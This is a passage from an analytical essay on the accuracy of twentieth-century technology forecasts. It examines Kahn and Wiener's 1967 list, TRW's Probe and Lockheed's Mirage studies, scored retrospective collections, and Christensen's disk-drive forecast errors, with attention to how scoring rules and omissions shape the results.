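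Albright averaged the eight scores for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The best-rated were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation for short and long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and similar jobs, and an inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

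Averaging the judges' answers can produce odd results. If six judges answered "Okay" and two answered "Not Yet", the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. Four answers of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" would average exactly 2, and the forecast would pass even though only half the panel thought it had come true. Muehlhauser objects that averaging ranks like these is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

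The choice of judge matters more. Albright's panellists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, especially where the wording was vague, as with "New techniques for keeping physically fit". Rantanen (2007), who was compiling a similar list for the years up to 2040, counted only about 20 of the hundred as having happened by 2000. The exact figure of 45% is therefore unreliable, though it seems fairly ordinary. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of an earlier set of predictions had come true or were coming true.

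Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. The forecasters are remembered for missing the personal computer, but they did best in computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts were accurate. No other group did better than about 50%.

Albright's judges scored only the predictions on the list, so a forecaster could get 80% of his computing predictions right and still leave out the most important development in the field. Even so, the score is evidence against the broad claim that Kahn and Wiener misunderstood where computing was going.

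Albright's explanation is that computing and communication had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which people could already see in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment with the technology, and their experiments led to further improvements, which kept the trend going. He suggests looking for similar trends when making forecasts today. Extrapolation is the problem in the theories of insider error, but it worked very well here.

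Forecasters have difficulty knowing in advance which trends will last. Kay points out that transport had been improving just as impressively as computing. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner, and thirty years later they could do it in six hours by jet. Projecting that progress forward would have led someone to expect giant supersonic airliners, as Kahn and Wiener did, but the crossing in 1999 was essentially the same as in 1969. Kay concludes that anyone who had extended past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have forecast far more change than occurred. Albright's account of why the computing trend continued is plausible, but he offered it after he knew which of the nine fields had done well.

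### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener put no probability on individual innovations, but they did comment on the list as a whole. They wrote that for each innovation one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true. About 45 did, so if his reading is right, they were extremely overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

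Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving, with a great likelihood perhaps meaning 65% to 90%. They would then have expected about 59 to 86 of those innovations to arrive, and would still have been overconfident, but less so.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%. This argument is clever but relies heavily on a casual phrase, and Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely as a group.

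Muehlhauser also notes that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so it is hard to say how surprising or obvious each one was. He adds that many items were ambiguous, and that Kahn and Wiener denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. In the Daedalus paper they called their main projection "surprise-free" and said it would be very surprising if the next thirty-three years brought no technological surprises. That caveat covers what they left out, but it is a poor excuse for including undersea colonies and human hibernation.

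The charge of overconfidence seems right on balance, but it is weaker for computing and communication, where the 80% success rate is not far below 90% to 95%. Most of the error was in other fields, where Kahn and Wiener seem to have been just as confident. They had no good way to tell which of their forecasts were strong and which were weak.

### Where the forecasters worked

The list is weak evidence about established companies because Kahn and Wiener were much closer to outsiders than to insiders on computers. They worked at a think tank that sold no computers and had no computer customers to please. In a footnote, they thanked four people for suggestions but did not identify any of them as a computer maker.

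The utility's advocates were insiders in the field, and some of them fit the theory quite well. Fano was helping to promote time-sharing at MIT and began his public forecast with the words "Extrapolating the state of the art". But he and McCarthy were extrapolating from their own experiments, not describing a better version of what the big manufacturers sold. The largest computer companies had not designed their products to support such experiments. McCarthy complained that the design of IBM's machines made time-sharing very expensive, that Univac and General Electric were not much better, and that smaller firms such as Digital Equipment Corporation were in a somewhat stronger position. Fano's own installation cost roughly 50% more than an ordinary one because it needed special equipment. To learn what established companies expected, one has to look at their own forecasts from the same years.

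## How TRW and Lockheed forecast their own futures in the 1960s

At a symposium in Alamogordo, New Mexico, in October 1967, speakers from two established companies explained how their firms forecast their own futures. Harper North spoke for TRW, which made car parts, aircraft parts, electronics and spacecraft, and Harold Linstone spoke for Lockheed, which made aircraft and missiles. The proceedings, *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (Martino and Oberbeck, 1967), include the discussion after each paper, in which both men were unusually frank. Because they were describing their own work and showed only a sample of their forecasts, the papers are better evidence of how the companies made forecasts than of how well they did it.

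### The question TRW asked

TRW grew out of a 1958 merger between Thompson Products, a Cleveland parts manufacturer, and Ramo-Wooldridge, a Californian firm that directed the engineering of the Air Force's long-range missiles. Its sales in 1965 were $665 million, according to *The Way They Think at TRW* (2012), a blog's copy of what seems to be a 1966 magazine profile. Of its four product groups, Automotive sold valves and steering linkage, Equipment sold jet engine parts, Electronics sold components such as coils for colour televisions, and Systems built spacecraft.

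Late in 1965 North's assistant, Don Pyke, showed him an article about a Delphi survey of the future, and the two decided to try the method on TRW in a project they called Probe. They asked the heads of the four groups to nominate their most imaginative but practical engineers and scientists, and 27 people took part. They asked each person to list the technical events he expected between 1966 and 1985 that would substantially affect his group's current or potential products. For each event he gave the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of happening.

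The panellists had about a month and made their lists separately, though they could consult anyone in the company. North and Pyke then merged the answers, sent the draft back for corrections, and produced a 50-page booklet listing 401 events.

The question made every panellist start from what his group sold, so an automotive engineer who foresaw the home computer would have had no reason to write it down. The instructions also discouraged panellists from listing unlikely events, because North wanted only those they thought would occur. Someone who gave an invention a 30% chance of arriving by 1985 could not name a date within the period by which its chance would reach 50%.

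The choice of panel had a similar effect, since the people running the existing businesses picked specialists from those businesses. North remarked that the events predicted for the electronics group matched its focus on components rather than whole systems. Because North had asked the specialists about their own products, we can't tell from this result whether they failed to imagine anything beyond better versions of those products or just answered the question.

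Sorting the answers probably mattered less, since it removed nothing from the list, but it did organize events by their relevance to TRW. North and Pyke reduced some 40 categories to 15, with what North called a little "shoe-horning". They put an event that fitted several categories into the one through which they expected it to affect TRW most.

It was a mistake to send the draft back to the panellists with dates already filled in, because most of them agreed with those dates. North thought laziness was probably the cause where the final estimates showed no spread at all. The agreement on those events is therefore weak evidence of what the panellists believed.

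### Electric cars and three-dimensional films

Probe also included a forecast that new battery-powered vehicles, for both personal and public transport, would be in common use by 1980. This fits poorly with the theory that insiders are narrow-minded, because TRW was the leading American producer of car engine valves, which purely electric cars do not have.

TRW's planners saw that electric cars could threaten its existing business. Pyke had devised the SOON chart, short for "Sequence of Opportunities and Negatives", which worked back from a forecast event to the developments that would have to come first. It then added by-products that TRW might sell and threats to its existing products. North presented the charts for electric cars to TRW's top managers in July 1967. The threats included lost valve sales and the possible obsolescence of the steering and suspension parts that TRW made in volume.

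A company's own engineers named a technology that could destroy one of its main products, and its planners told management. The wording of the question may have helped. Making a product useless is a substantial effect, so asking about effects on existing products can bring in threats as well as improvements.

In the discussion, North recalled that some of the original answers were "unbelievably loose", such as a prediction that there would be quite a few electric cars by a certain date. He and his fellow planner Pyke made this more definite on their own initiative, and the panellists sharpened it further in the second round. The panel correctly identified what could hurt the company, but the date was wrong by decades. If TRW had abandoned valves in 1967, it would have given up a good business for a market that did not yet exist.

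Probe also wrongly expected three-dimensional colour films by about 1972, a forecast that had more to do with excitement about lasers than with car parts. Film-makers would record the films as holograms with lasers of two or three colours, and audiences would watch them in ordinary white light. North and Pyke charted the advances this would need in lasers, recording materials and projection. They also looked for by-products, including better laser machining and underwater exploration with green lasers.

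Their chart extended to holographic television in the home. Broadcasters would have to transmit about 2.5 × 10^12 bits per second, 100,000 times what a 25-megabit internet connection carries, or find a way to leave out redundant information. The planners identified this severe obstacle to the television version but still treated the films as a reasonable prospect for the early 1970s.

The panel gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its stated date. If the panel was well calibrated, roughly 200 of the 401 events should have happened by their dates, and the rest later or not at all. One missed date is therefore weak evidence against the panel. But cinemas were still not showing holographic films in 1985, when Probe's period ended, so that forecast also failed a more generous test.

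### What Probe left out

North told the symposium that Probe had covered some very important areas only sparsely, including microelectronics and automotive developments. The microelectronics gap fits quite well with the usual view that insiders mainly forecast improvements to their own products, but the automotive gap doesn't. TRW had a large automotive group, so on that view its staff should have made many forecasts about cars.

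Haste and lack of enthusiasm may better explain the gap. The panellists worked on Probe in their spare time, and North admitted that he and Pyke had pushed the first round through quickly. When they first presented the idea at dinner meetings, the Los Angeles engineers were encouraging but reserved, while Cleveland's "experienced and conservative automotive engineers were merely reserved".

TRW staff asked for more than 400 copies of Probe. In May 1967 Business Week reported that technological forecasting was part of the company's long-range planning, but according to North, neither the corporation nor its groups had yet formally used Probe in their plans. Some of Probe's forecasts also contradicted one another because they dated events earlier than other events that would have to happen first.

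North and Pyke were already working on Probe II, which involved about 140 people. They drew up a table of technical categories and company divisions, and for each category they chose one or more panellists from every division with an interest in it. This was a sensible way to fill gaps in subjects that TRW cared about, but a subject that interested no division would have no panellist.

North said Probe II would concentrate on areas of prime interest to TRW, "however romantic and sensational other possible speculations may seem". He narrowed the focus because many of the events in the first Probe were too big for TRW to develop and pay for alone. He compared that list to a road map that showed only large cities, and he expected the company to find its best opportunities in the villages, the smaller products that would emerge along the way.

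The new questionnaire was better in one respect, because it required panellists to give the dates by which they thought each event had a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. This would allow a much fuller check of their calibration. Panellists also rated each event's feasibility for the producer and its desirability to the customer, as a guide to potential demand.

Linstone objected to the last of these ratings, because it left engineers to do the market analysis. He said engineers had been wrong before and that he would have liked to hear from economists and sociologists. North replied that many marketing people now came from technical backgrounds, but agreed that engineers could be wrong again.

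### Lockheed's attempt to escape its own divisions

Linstone's paper began with almost the same complaint that Bower and Christensen made in 1995. He said that every division of a company makes plans, and that these are mostly short- and medium-range projections and "extrapolation of current lines of business or normal system improvement cycles". He gave no figures, so this is an experienced planner's impression. But he formed it decades before the theory of disruptive innovation became popular, so he can't have been fitting his memories to the theory.

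His remedy was a series of company-funded studies called Mirage, run by a team at the head office. He did the first, Mirage 70, for Hughes Aircraft in 1959 and 1960 with a team of seven, of whom he was the oldest at 35. It covered the years 1965–70, and Mirage 75 and Mirage 80 each moved that period forward by five years. An average of 15 technical people worked on Mirage 80 for about a year.

The Mirage 80 team imposed artificial constraints on the people it questioned. Linstone wanted to avoid "the familiar more of the same response" from the military user and to get more imaginative ideas from the technologists. He compared this to the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's advisers offered three conventional choices (do nothing, invade or bomb) and three less orthodox ones (diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro or a blockade).

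The team concluded that many future conflicts would require forces that could arrive quickly and control an enemy without destroying it. Its suggestions included jamming navigation systems, disabling ships' propellers, sealing borders with barriers, and temporarily diverting irrigation water. It also asked what a new capability would need to work. The team studied how far computers could automate contingency planning, because a force that could deploy rapidly would be of little use if the military took months to revise its plans.

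Few of these ideas were improved aeroplanes, which suggests that a company can get unusual answers from its own staff if it rules out the usual ones. However, Linstone said that the studies dealt only with defence and space, meaning the Department of Defense and NASA. Lockheed was asking what its existing kind of customer might need in 1975, and it left out anyone who had never bought from a defence contractor. If the theories that blame attention to present customers are right, Lockheed would have been most likely to miss something among the people it left out.

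Linstone's experience also suggests that those customers would have been poor guides. At RAND, he and his colleagues gave the Marine Corps 16 scenarios and asked how it would respond 10 or 15 years ahead, but the answers were disappointingly familiar. In 1961 he saw more than ten teams of Army officers present national strategies for 1971, and was amazed that they differed over details such as whether to keep five or six divisions in Europe. He also described a naval magazine that illustrated its articles on the Navy of the 1970s with a manufacturer's pictures of imaginative new systems. The articles were conservative and never mentioned the pictures.

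A Marine colonel in the audience said that the Marine Corps had set up a panel to look ahead to 1985, and that its commandant had proposed sending a battalion anywhere in the world by rocket in 45 minutes. The idea was judged technically feasible by 1985 but not practical.

Joseph Martino, an Air Force officer who helped to organise the proceedings, warned that when the same people study a subject intensively, their work becomes an art form with fixed rules, like the detective novel. Linstone agreed that such inbreeding was always a danger and was not sure his team had entirely escaped it. He said that a group that has made one forecast tends to defend it in the next, so he preferred to bring in mostly new people each time.

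### What the companies did with the forecasts

Mirage 70's recommendations were hard to put into practice because nobody from the divisions had worked on the study. Mirage 70 had made strong statements about guerrilla warfare in 1959 and 1960. Two and a half years later, people asked Linstone whether the company might start a small guerrilla warfare laboratory, but by then any advantage had gone.

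Lockheed borrowed people from its divisions for the Mirage 80 study, and its president later asked what the divisions were doing about the results. Linstone saw the greatest effect in a couple of small divisions that could not afford such studies themselves. Involving the divisions made action more likely, but it also brought in the people whose plans Linstone had criticised for extrapolating.

North had also seen good forecasts go unused. When an audience member asked whether anyone at TRW had ever refused to fund an area that later proved profitable, or could have, he answered, "Yes, very definitely". A colleague had told him the week before that TRW could have had sales of $250 million in one field instead of about $50 million. This is one man's hindsight, but it describes a company failing to act on a forecast it already had.

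Another fault of Lockheed's ten-year plans, Linstone complained, was that the planners set goals and then essentially filled in enough business to reach them. Though anecdotal, his account directly supports the idea that a large company's need for growth can distort its written forecasts.

### How the forecasts turned out

Linstone thought the Mirage 70 study had done well. In 1960 it had forecast that a shortage of transport could severely limit American military operations in 1965–70, and he compared this forecast with the Defense Department's later changes to its transport plans. But he chose the examples himself and didn't list all the study's forecasts with their outcomes.

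When someone asked North for evidence that Probe's forecasts were valid, he said that the project was too young, and joked that he might not want to come to next year's meeting. He added that all the events whose expected dates had changed in the first two years were now expected sooner. For example, the price of microelectronics for televisions had fallen much faster than he would have predicted.

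Nobody appears to have published a score for Probe's 401 events since then. The nearest thing is *Megamistakes*, a 1989 book by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, which included Probe among dozens of old forecasting studies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* gives the overall success rate of the forecasts in the book as about 20%. That figure covers many kinds of forecast from many sources, so it doesn't show whether Probe did better or worse.

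Schnaars found that most forecasts of growth markets were far too optimistic, whereas North had worried that his were too cautious. Both may have been right. According to passages from Schnaars's book quoted in *quote dump for megamistakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, computers were the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. North's example of excessive caution came from microelectronics, the technology behind that success and one of the fields that Probe had barely covered.

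Any score would also depend on when the forecasts were judged. *Back to the future again* (1989), Management Today's review of the book, objected that many of the forecasts Schnaars had dismissed were starting to look plausible again. Probe's forecast of electric vehicles would have been a clear miss in 1989, but a judge today would probably say that the panel was right about the technology and badly wrong about the date. Probe II would have made a much better test because it gave three dates for each event, but TRW intended to mark all of the study's results "TRW Private".

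## Scored collections of old technology forecasts

Researchers have scored hundreds of other forecasts from the twentieth century. Two studies of long-range technology forecasts put their accuracy at 14% and 76%, and much of that gap comes from how strictly the researchers scored them. The collections still help to show whether experts forecast worse than other people, and whether they expect too much or too little. They help much less with the main complaint about insiders, because hardly anyone has scored what forecasters left out.

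### Experts compared with other forecasters

Wise counted how many American predictions made from 1890 to 1940 came true, and compared the accuracy of experts with that of other people. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

This result counts against both sides of the argument about insiders. Specialists should have done worse than everyone else if working in a field narrowed their vision, and better if it gave them useful knowledge. But specialists may have taken on harder questions than amateurs, which would hide a real difference in skill. Wise also counted predictions he thought were still coming true, so his total depends partly on his own view of the future.

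Two of his other findings are relevant to the theories of insider error. People were significantly better at predicting technologies than at predicting their effects, which fits the story of GPS and its designers. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies for *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND published of its own method, and reported considerable evidence that laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable answers. He wanted companies and governments to stop using the conventional method until experiments had shown that it worked. If he was right about the answers, what a Delphi survey left out may tell us little about insiders, because laymen would have left out the same things.

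For its best-known Delphi survey, RAND asked 82 experts in 1964 about the future of subjects such as medicine, space and the weather. Bauman (2020) reviewed their forecasts informally for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and credited the panel with predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. Its misses included control of the ageing process and a world population of 8 billion in 2100, which the world had almost reached by 2020. One panellist expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Bauman gave no score, and at least one of the hits was easy, since American doctors were already prescribing the contraceptive pill in 1964.

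Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did score the survey, along with 15 other documents containing forecasts for ten or more years ahead. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, which covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to check and established what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for the year 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

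About 35% of the 435 forecasts passed. Of Kahn and Wiener's 32 forecasts, 12 passed (38%), somewhat below the 45% that Albright's judges gave them. Only 11 of the RAND panel's 61 passed (18%).

Mullins concluded that trend analysis beats expert opinion, since forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%. However, all but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, which covered topics such as gravity control, while the trend forecasts included United Nations projections of urban population, which is easier to predict. The experts may have scored lower because they forecast badly, or only because RAND asked them harder questions.

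Mullins also concluded that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the results don't support this for experts. Their success rate was 17% after Mullins removed some outliers, and the statistical test showed only that this was not significantly worse than guessing. The 21% figure is also doubtful, because it assumes that every forecast event happens within 59 years. It therefore overstates how often a guess would succeed when the event may never happen. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, also found the comparison unconvincing.

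### How the marking rules change the result

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the forerunner of Mullins's study, came out of a project for the US Defense Department that covered about 300 technology forecasts. Under the same 30% rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did. Mullins found no such decline within the long range, where forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for ten years ahead.

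The much higher figure of 76% comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The paper assessed 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, drawn from five 1990s sources ranging from a think-tank report to an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The average score was 0.76.

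Kott and Perconti's rule was far more lenient than Fye and colleagues' 30% rule. They counted a technology as a success if any developed country had a fully tested system by 2020, or if it was on sale or in experimental use. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain sensor in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they would allow only 7.5 years either way, from mid-2012 to mid-2027. Kott and Perconti's mark would be the same whether or not armies bought the sensor in quantity.

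They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into a plain prediction. Some of the statements contradict each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. The 0.76 is therefore the score for a pool of opinions, and it may be that no single forecaster did that well.

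The differences within the study are more informative, because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, so Albright's similar result was not unique to Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

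Vague wording leaves scorers even more room for judgment. RAND's panel predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser pointed out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. The panel also expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins noted that the bazooka had appeared in 1942 and assumed the panel meant something else.

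Even careful scorers can disagree about whether a plainly worded forecast came true. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Readers of *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), an essay on three science-fiction writers' predictions, argued about whether he was right. The person who had collected the data marked the forecast wrong, reasoning that Heinlein was discussing retirement homes on the Moon and so must have meant travel for the masses.

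### Which way the errors run

In *Megamistakes*, Schnaars complained that forecasters expect too much of new technology, which is almost the opposite of Christensen's complaint. According to Management Today, he reckoned that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets materialise. Established companies made this mistake too. In the 1960s, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler spent millions of dollars on jet-powered cars, and Goodyear tested translucent tyres with light bulbs inside.

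Schnaars's evidence probably exaggerates how optimistic forecasters were. A prediction that a market will boom can hardly fail by being too low, so the errors in a collection of such predictions were bound to be mostly overestimates. Still, the forecasts of jet-powered cars are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders can imagine only small improvements.

Schnaars and Christensen could both be right, since a company might waste money on ten glamorous technologies and overlook the one that takes its market. Schnaars allowed for this when he told forecasters to be conservative about everything except where their competition would come from, because innovations often come from newcomers to an industry.

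Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey to review their predictions. The predictions turned out to have been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project. However, at most eight years had passed, so it was too early to judge any long-range predictions, and disappointed contributors may have judged their own predictions harshly.

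Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict this, but they could measure the error only for events that happened. After removing the outliers, Mullins had 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from the RAND survey, and could date the arrival of only 19 of the events. Those 19 came about six years sooner than the experts expected, on average. The experts were too cautious about many of the events that arrived and far too hopeful about the other 39, which the average leaves out because they have no arrival date.

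Computers were the great exception to Schnaars's rule. He and Sergio Carvalho examined them in a 2004 paper, *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, which the IT History Society describes in *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*. Schnaars and Carvalho read predictions about computers published from the mid-1940s to 1964, and compared the hypothesis that nobody foresaw the machines' potential with the hypothesis that forecasters expected too much, as they usually do.

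They found that forecasters were pessimistic about computers in the 1940s, wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s and realistic from 1958. It was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. Their expectations then soared, but soaring sales kept the forecasts from looking foolish. AT&T was just as enthusiastic about its Picturephone, a video telephone, and greatly overestimated the demand.

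This is good evidence that experts as a group did not overlook computers. But the study stops in 1964, more than a decade before personal computers became a business. In 1955, a forecast of a booming computer market meant more sales of the large machines that IBM and its rivals already made, which is the kind of growth insiders are supposed to be good at predicting.

### The "five computers" remark

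The prediction of a world market for five computers supposedly dates from 1943. Experts did underrate computers at that time, according to Schnaars and Carvalho, but people still quote the prediction as if it summed up the history of forecasting. Kott (2019) opened *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* with it, a year after publishing the study that gave forecasts an average score of 0.76. He sensibly wrote only that Thomas Watson "is said to have predicted" it.

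Watson probably never said it. The usual explanation is that someone garbled a remark his son, Thomas Watson Jr., made at IBM's 1953 shareholders' meeting. The younger Watson said that IBM had taken plans for a new computer, the 701, to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If that is the origin, the remark was about IBM learning from customers that its forecast had been too cautious.

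Even a genuine quotation would be poor evidence, for the same reason that the collected dismissals of Apple are. If 1,000 executives make ten forecasts each and get 95% of them right, they will still make 500 mistakes. That is more than enough to fill a book of blunders, and a reader couldn't tell from the book that the executives were excellent forecasters.

### Counting what forecasters left out

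Scorers can find false alarms in a published list of forecasts, but to find omissions they have to consult other sources and decide which developments the forecaster should have included. Kott and Perconti did not attempt this, and said that leaving it out was perhaps a far more profound limitation of their study than the difficulties of scoring.

In 1992 the National Research Council completed STAR21, a study of future military technology, for the US Army. The Army later had the forecasts assessed. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) interviewed the Army's senior scientists about 104 topics. The scientists could rate a forecast as about right, too high, too low or wrong. They could also name developments that STAR21 had missed entirely, which gave the Army a partial count of omissions. Very few topics were rated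 too low, and the rest were divided about evenly among the other four categories. The most important miss was the World Wide Web. Overall, the scientists gave STAR21 a grade of about C.

A later paper, *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (Lyons, Chait and Valdes, 2009), added the spread of wireless technology to the misses and concluded: "Revolutions are difficult to predict; evolutionary changes are easier." This is close to the standard claim about insiders, and it comes from people who did look for omissions. But the scientists named whatever came to mind, and by 2008 they knew which technologies had become famous. Most of them had read only extracts from a summary of STAR21, and some of the developments they called missing were in other parts of the study. Evolutionary changes were not always easy to predict either. STAR21 underestimated progress in computer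 memories, which had been improving on the usual measures for decades.

Henry Kressel, a former head of electronics research at RCA's laboratories, reached a similar verdict in Asia Times on a 652-page technology forecast that the accounting firm Price Waterhouse published in September 1994. He judged it broadly right about "evolutionary" technologies such as speech recognition, but thought it had missed the revolutionary ones that depended on the internet and wireless communication.

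The passages he quotes suggest a narrower failure. Price Waterhouse's forecasters called the global discovery of the internet perhaps the most significant trend of the previous two years. They noticed that small wireless computers were becoming popular and expected online shopping to become practical, though not to replace the shopping mall soon. They did not anticipate the smartphone or say which services people would build on the internet. A marker would therefore pass them on foreseeing the technology but not on foreseeing the products.

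*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is the most direct attempt to count both kinds of error. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named ten emerging technologies in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and said they would soon have a profound impact on the economy. Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four of the 40 had passed $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and seven were too vague to check.

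Funk then found eight other technologies that had passed $10 billion but that the magazine had never named. The largest were smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with network connections) at $130 billion. By this count, *Technology Review* named four of the 12 big successes. The true share could be lower, since Funk took the missed technologies from the business press and did not claim that the list was complete.

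The score could also be higher, because it depends heavily on what counts as the same technology. Funk used sales of "big data" to represent data mining, which was generous. But the magazine had also named wireless sensor networks, which overlap with the internet of things, and grid computing, a forerunner of the cloud. Counting those two as matches would raise the score from four out of 12 to six.

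Funk's explanation for the omissions also fits poorly with the usual story about insiders. The magazine's editors had consulted leading experts, apparently university researchers, and many of their choices sound like research fields rather than products. Funk suspected that entrepreneurs and people in private firms, especially internet firms, would have done better, but did not test their forecasts.

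To score omissions properly, someone would have to list the important innovations by a fixed rule without looking at the forecasts. The rule might be to include every new kind of product with sales above $10 billion by a certain year. Two people could compile the list separately to check how complete it was. If one found 40 innovations, the other found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the second person would have found half of the first person's innovations. If they had worked independently, that would suggest the second person had found about half of all the innovations that qualified. The total would then be about 60, of which the two lists together would contain 50. If both people read the same newspapers, their lists would overlap more and the estimated total would be too low.

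The judges would also need to decide in advance how close a match had to be, and they should not know who made each forecast. They would have to allow for the length of the list, because if 40 innovations turn out to matter, a panel that may name only ten will miss at least 30, however good it is.

Testing the claim about insiders would also require asking outsiders the same question at the same time and letting them name the same number of technologies. If both groups missed 30 of the 40, working in the industry would not explain the misses. Wise's comparison of specialists with other people comes closest to this test, but it covered only the predictions they made, not the technologies they failed to mention.

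## Market forecasts compared with later sales

The disk-drive industry provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of forecasts for sustaining and disruptive technologies. From 1975, the trade publication Disk/Trend Report listed every disk drive on sale worldwide. Manufacturers gave it their confidential sales figures, and its staff interviewed leading customers and industry experts, analysed trends and built economic models. Each year they forecast shipments for the next four years, using the same methods for every kind of drive.

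*Discovering New and Emerging Markets* compares these forecasts with actual shipments of five drive designs during each design's first four years on sale. Christensen classed a design as sustaining if it sold to much the same buyers as earlier drives, and as disruptive if it opened a new market. The first design's name includes "Winchester", the industry's word for a sealed drive, while the other four are named only for the diameter of their disks.

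| Design | Christensen's label | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 14-inch Winchester | Sustaining | 7% |
| 2.5-inch | Sustaining | 8% |
| 3.5-inch | Disruptive | 35% |
| 5.25-inch | Disruptive | 265% |
| 1.8-inch | Disruptive | 550% |

### Too high or too low

People usually cite these figures as proof that experts overlook disruptive technologies, but the figures support that claim only if the forecasts were too low. Christensen's text gives the size of each error but not its direction. His figure sets each forecast at 100 and scales the actual shipments to match. Shipments cannot fall below zero, so a forecast can be too high by at most 100% on that scale. Errors of 265% and 550% would therefore mean that the industry shipped about 3.7 times as many 5.25-inch drives as Disk/Trend expected, and 6.5 times as many 1.8-inch drives. The three smaller errors could have been in either direction.

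An underestimate is plausible for the 5.25-inch drive, which went on sale in 1980 just as the desktop computer market was emerging, but much less plausible for the 1.8-inch drive. In November 1992, Disk/Trend expected the industry to ship 7.2 million drives of 1.8 inches or smaller in 1995, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1992)*. Yet the 1.8-inch market was worth only $130 million that year, according to passages from Christensen's book in book excerptise's *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Even at $50 each, a price that drive makers were struggling to reach, $130 million would buy only 2.6 million drives. Disk/Trend soon lowered its forecast to 4.4 million drives in 1996, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1993)*.

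Christensen may have used an earlier, lower forecast, or he may have measured the error against actual sales. In the second case, 550% would mean that the forecast was 6.5 times actual sales, so the most striking error in the comparison would be an overestimate. Either reading is consistent with his conclusion that experts cannot estimate the size of a market that does not exist yet, but an overestimate would contradict the popular version, in which experts fail to notice the market.

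### What five designs can show

If the labels were unrelated to accuracy, the two sustaining designs would still have the two smallest errors one time in ten, so the pattern is only suggestive. Percentages also exaggerate errors about small markets. A forecaster who expects sales of 100,000 drives when actual sales are 365,000 is off by 265%, or 265,000 drives. An 8% error in a market of five million is larger in absolute terms, at 400,000 drives.

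More worryingly, the labels "sustaining" and "disruptive" may depend on how the drives later sold. Christensen called the 2.5-inch drive sustaining because makers of portable computers were already buying 3.5-inch drives and wanted something smaller, lighter and tougher. The 1.8-inch drive was even smaller and lighter, so someone planning for portable computers in 1991 could have called it sustaining for the same reason. It counts as disruptive because its first buyers were mostly outside computing. If laptop makers had bought it in large numbers, the forecast might well have been closer to actual sales, and the drive would have been labelled sustaining.

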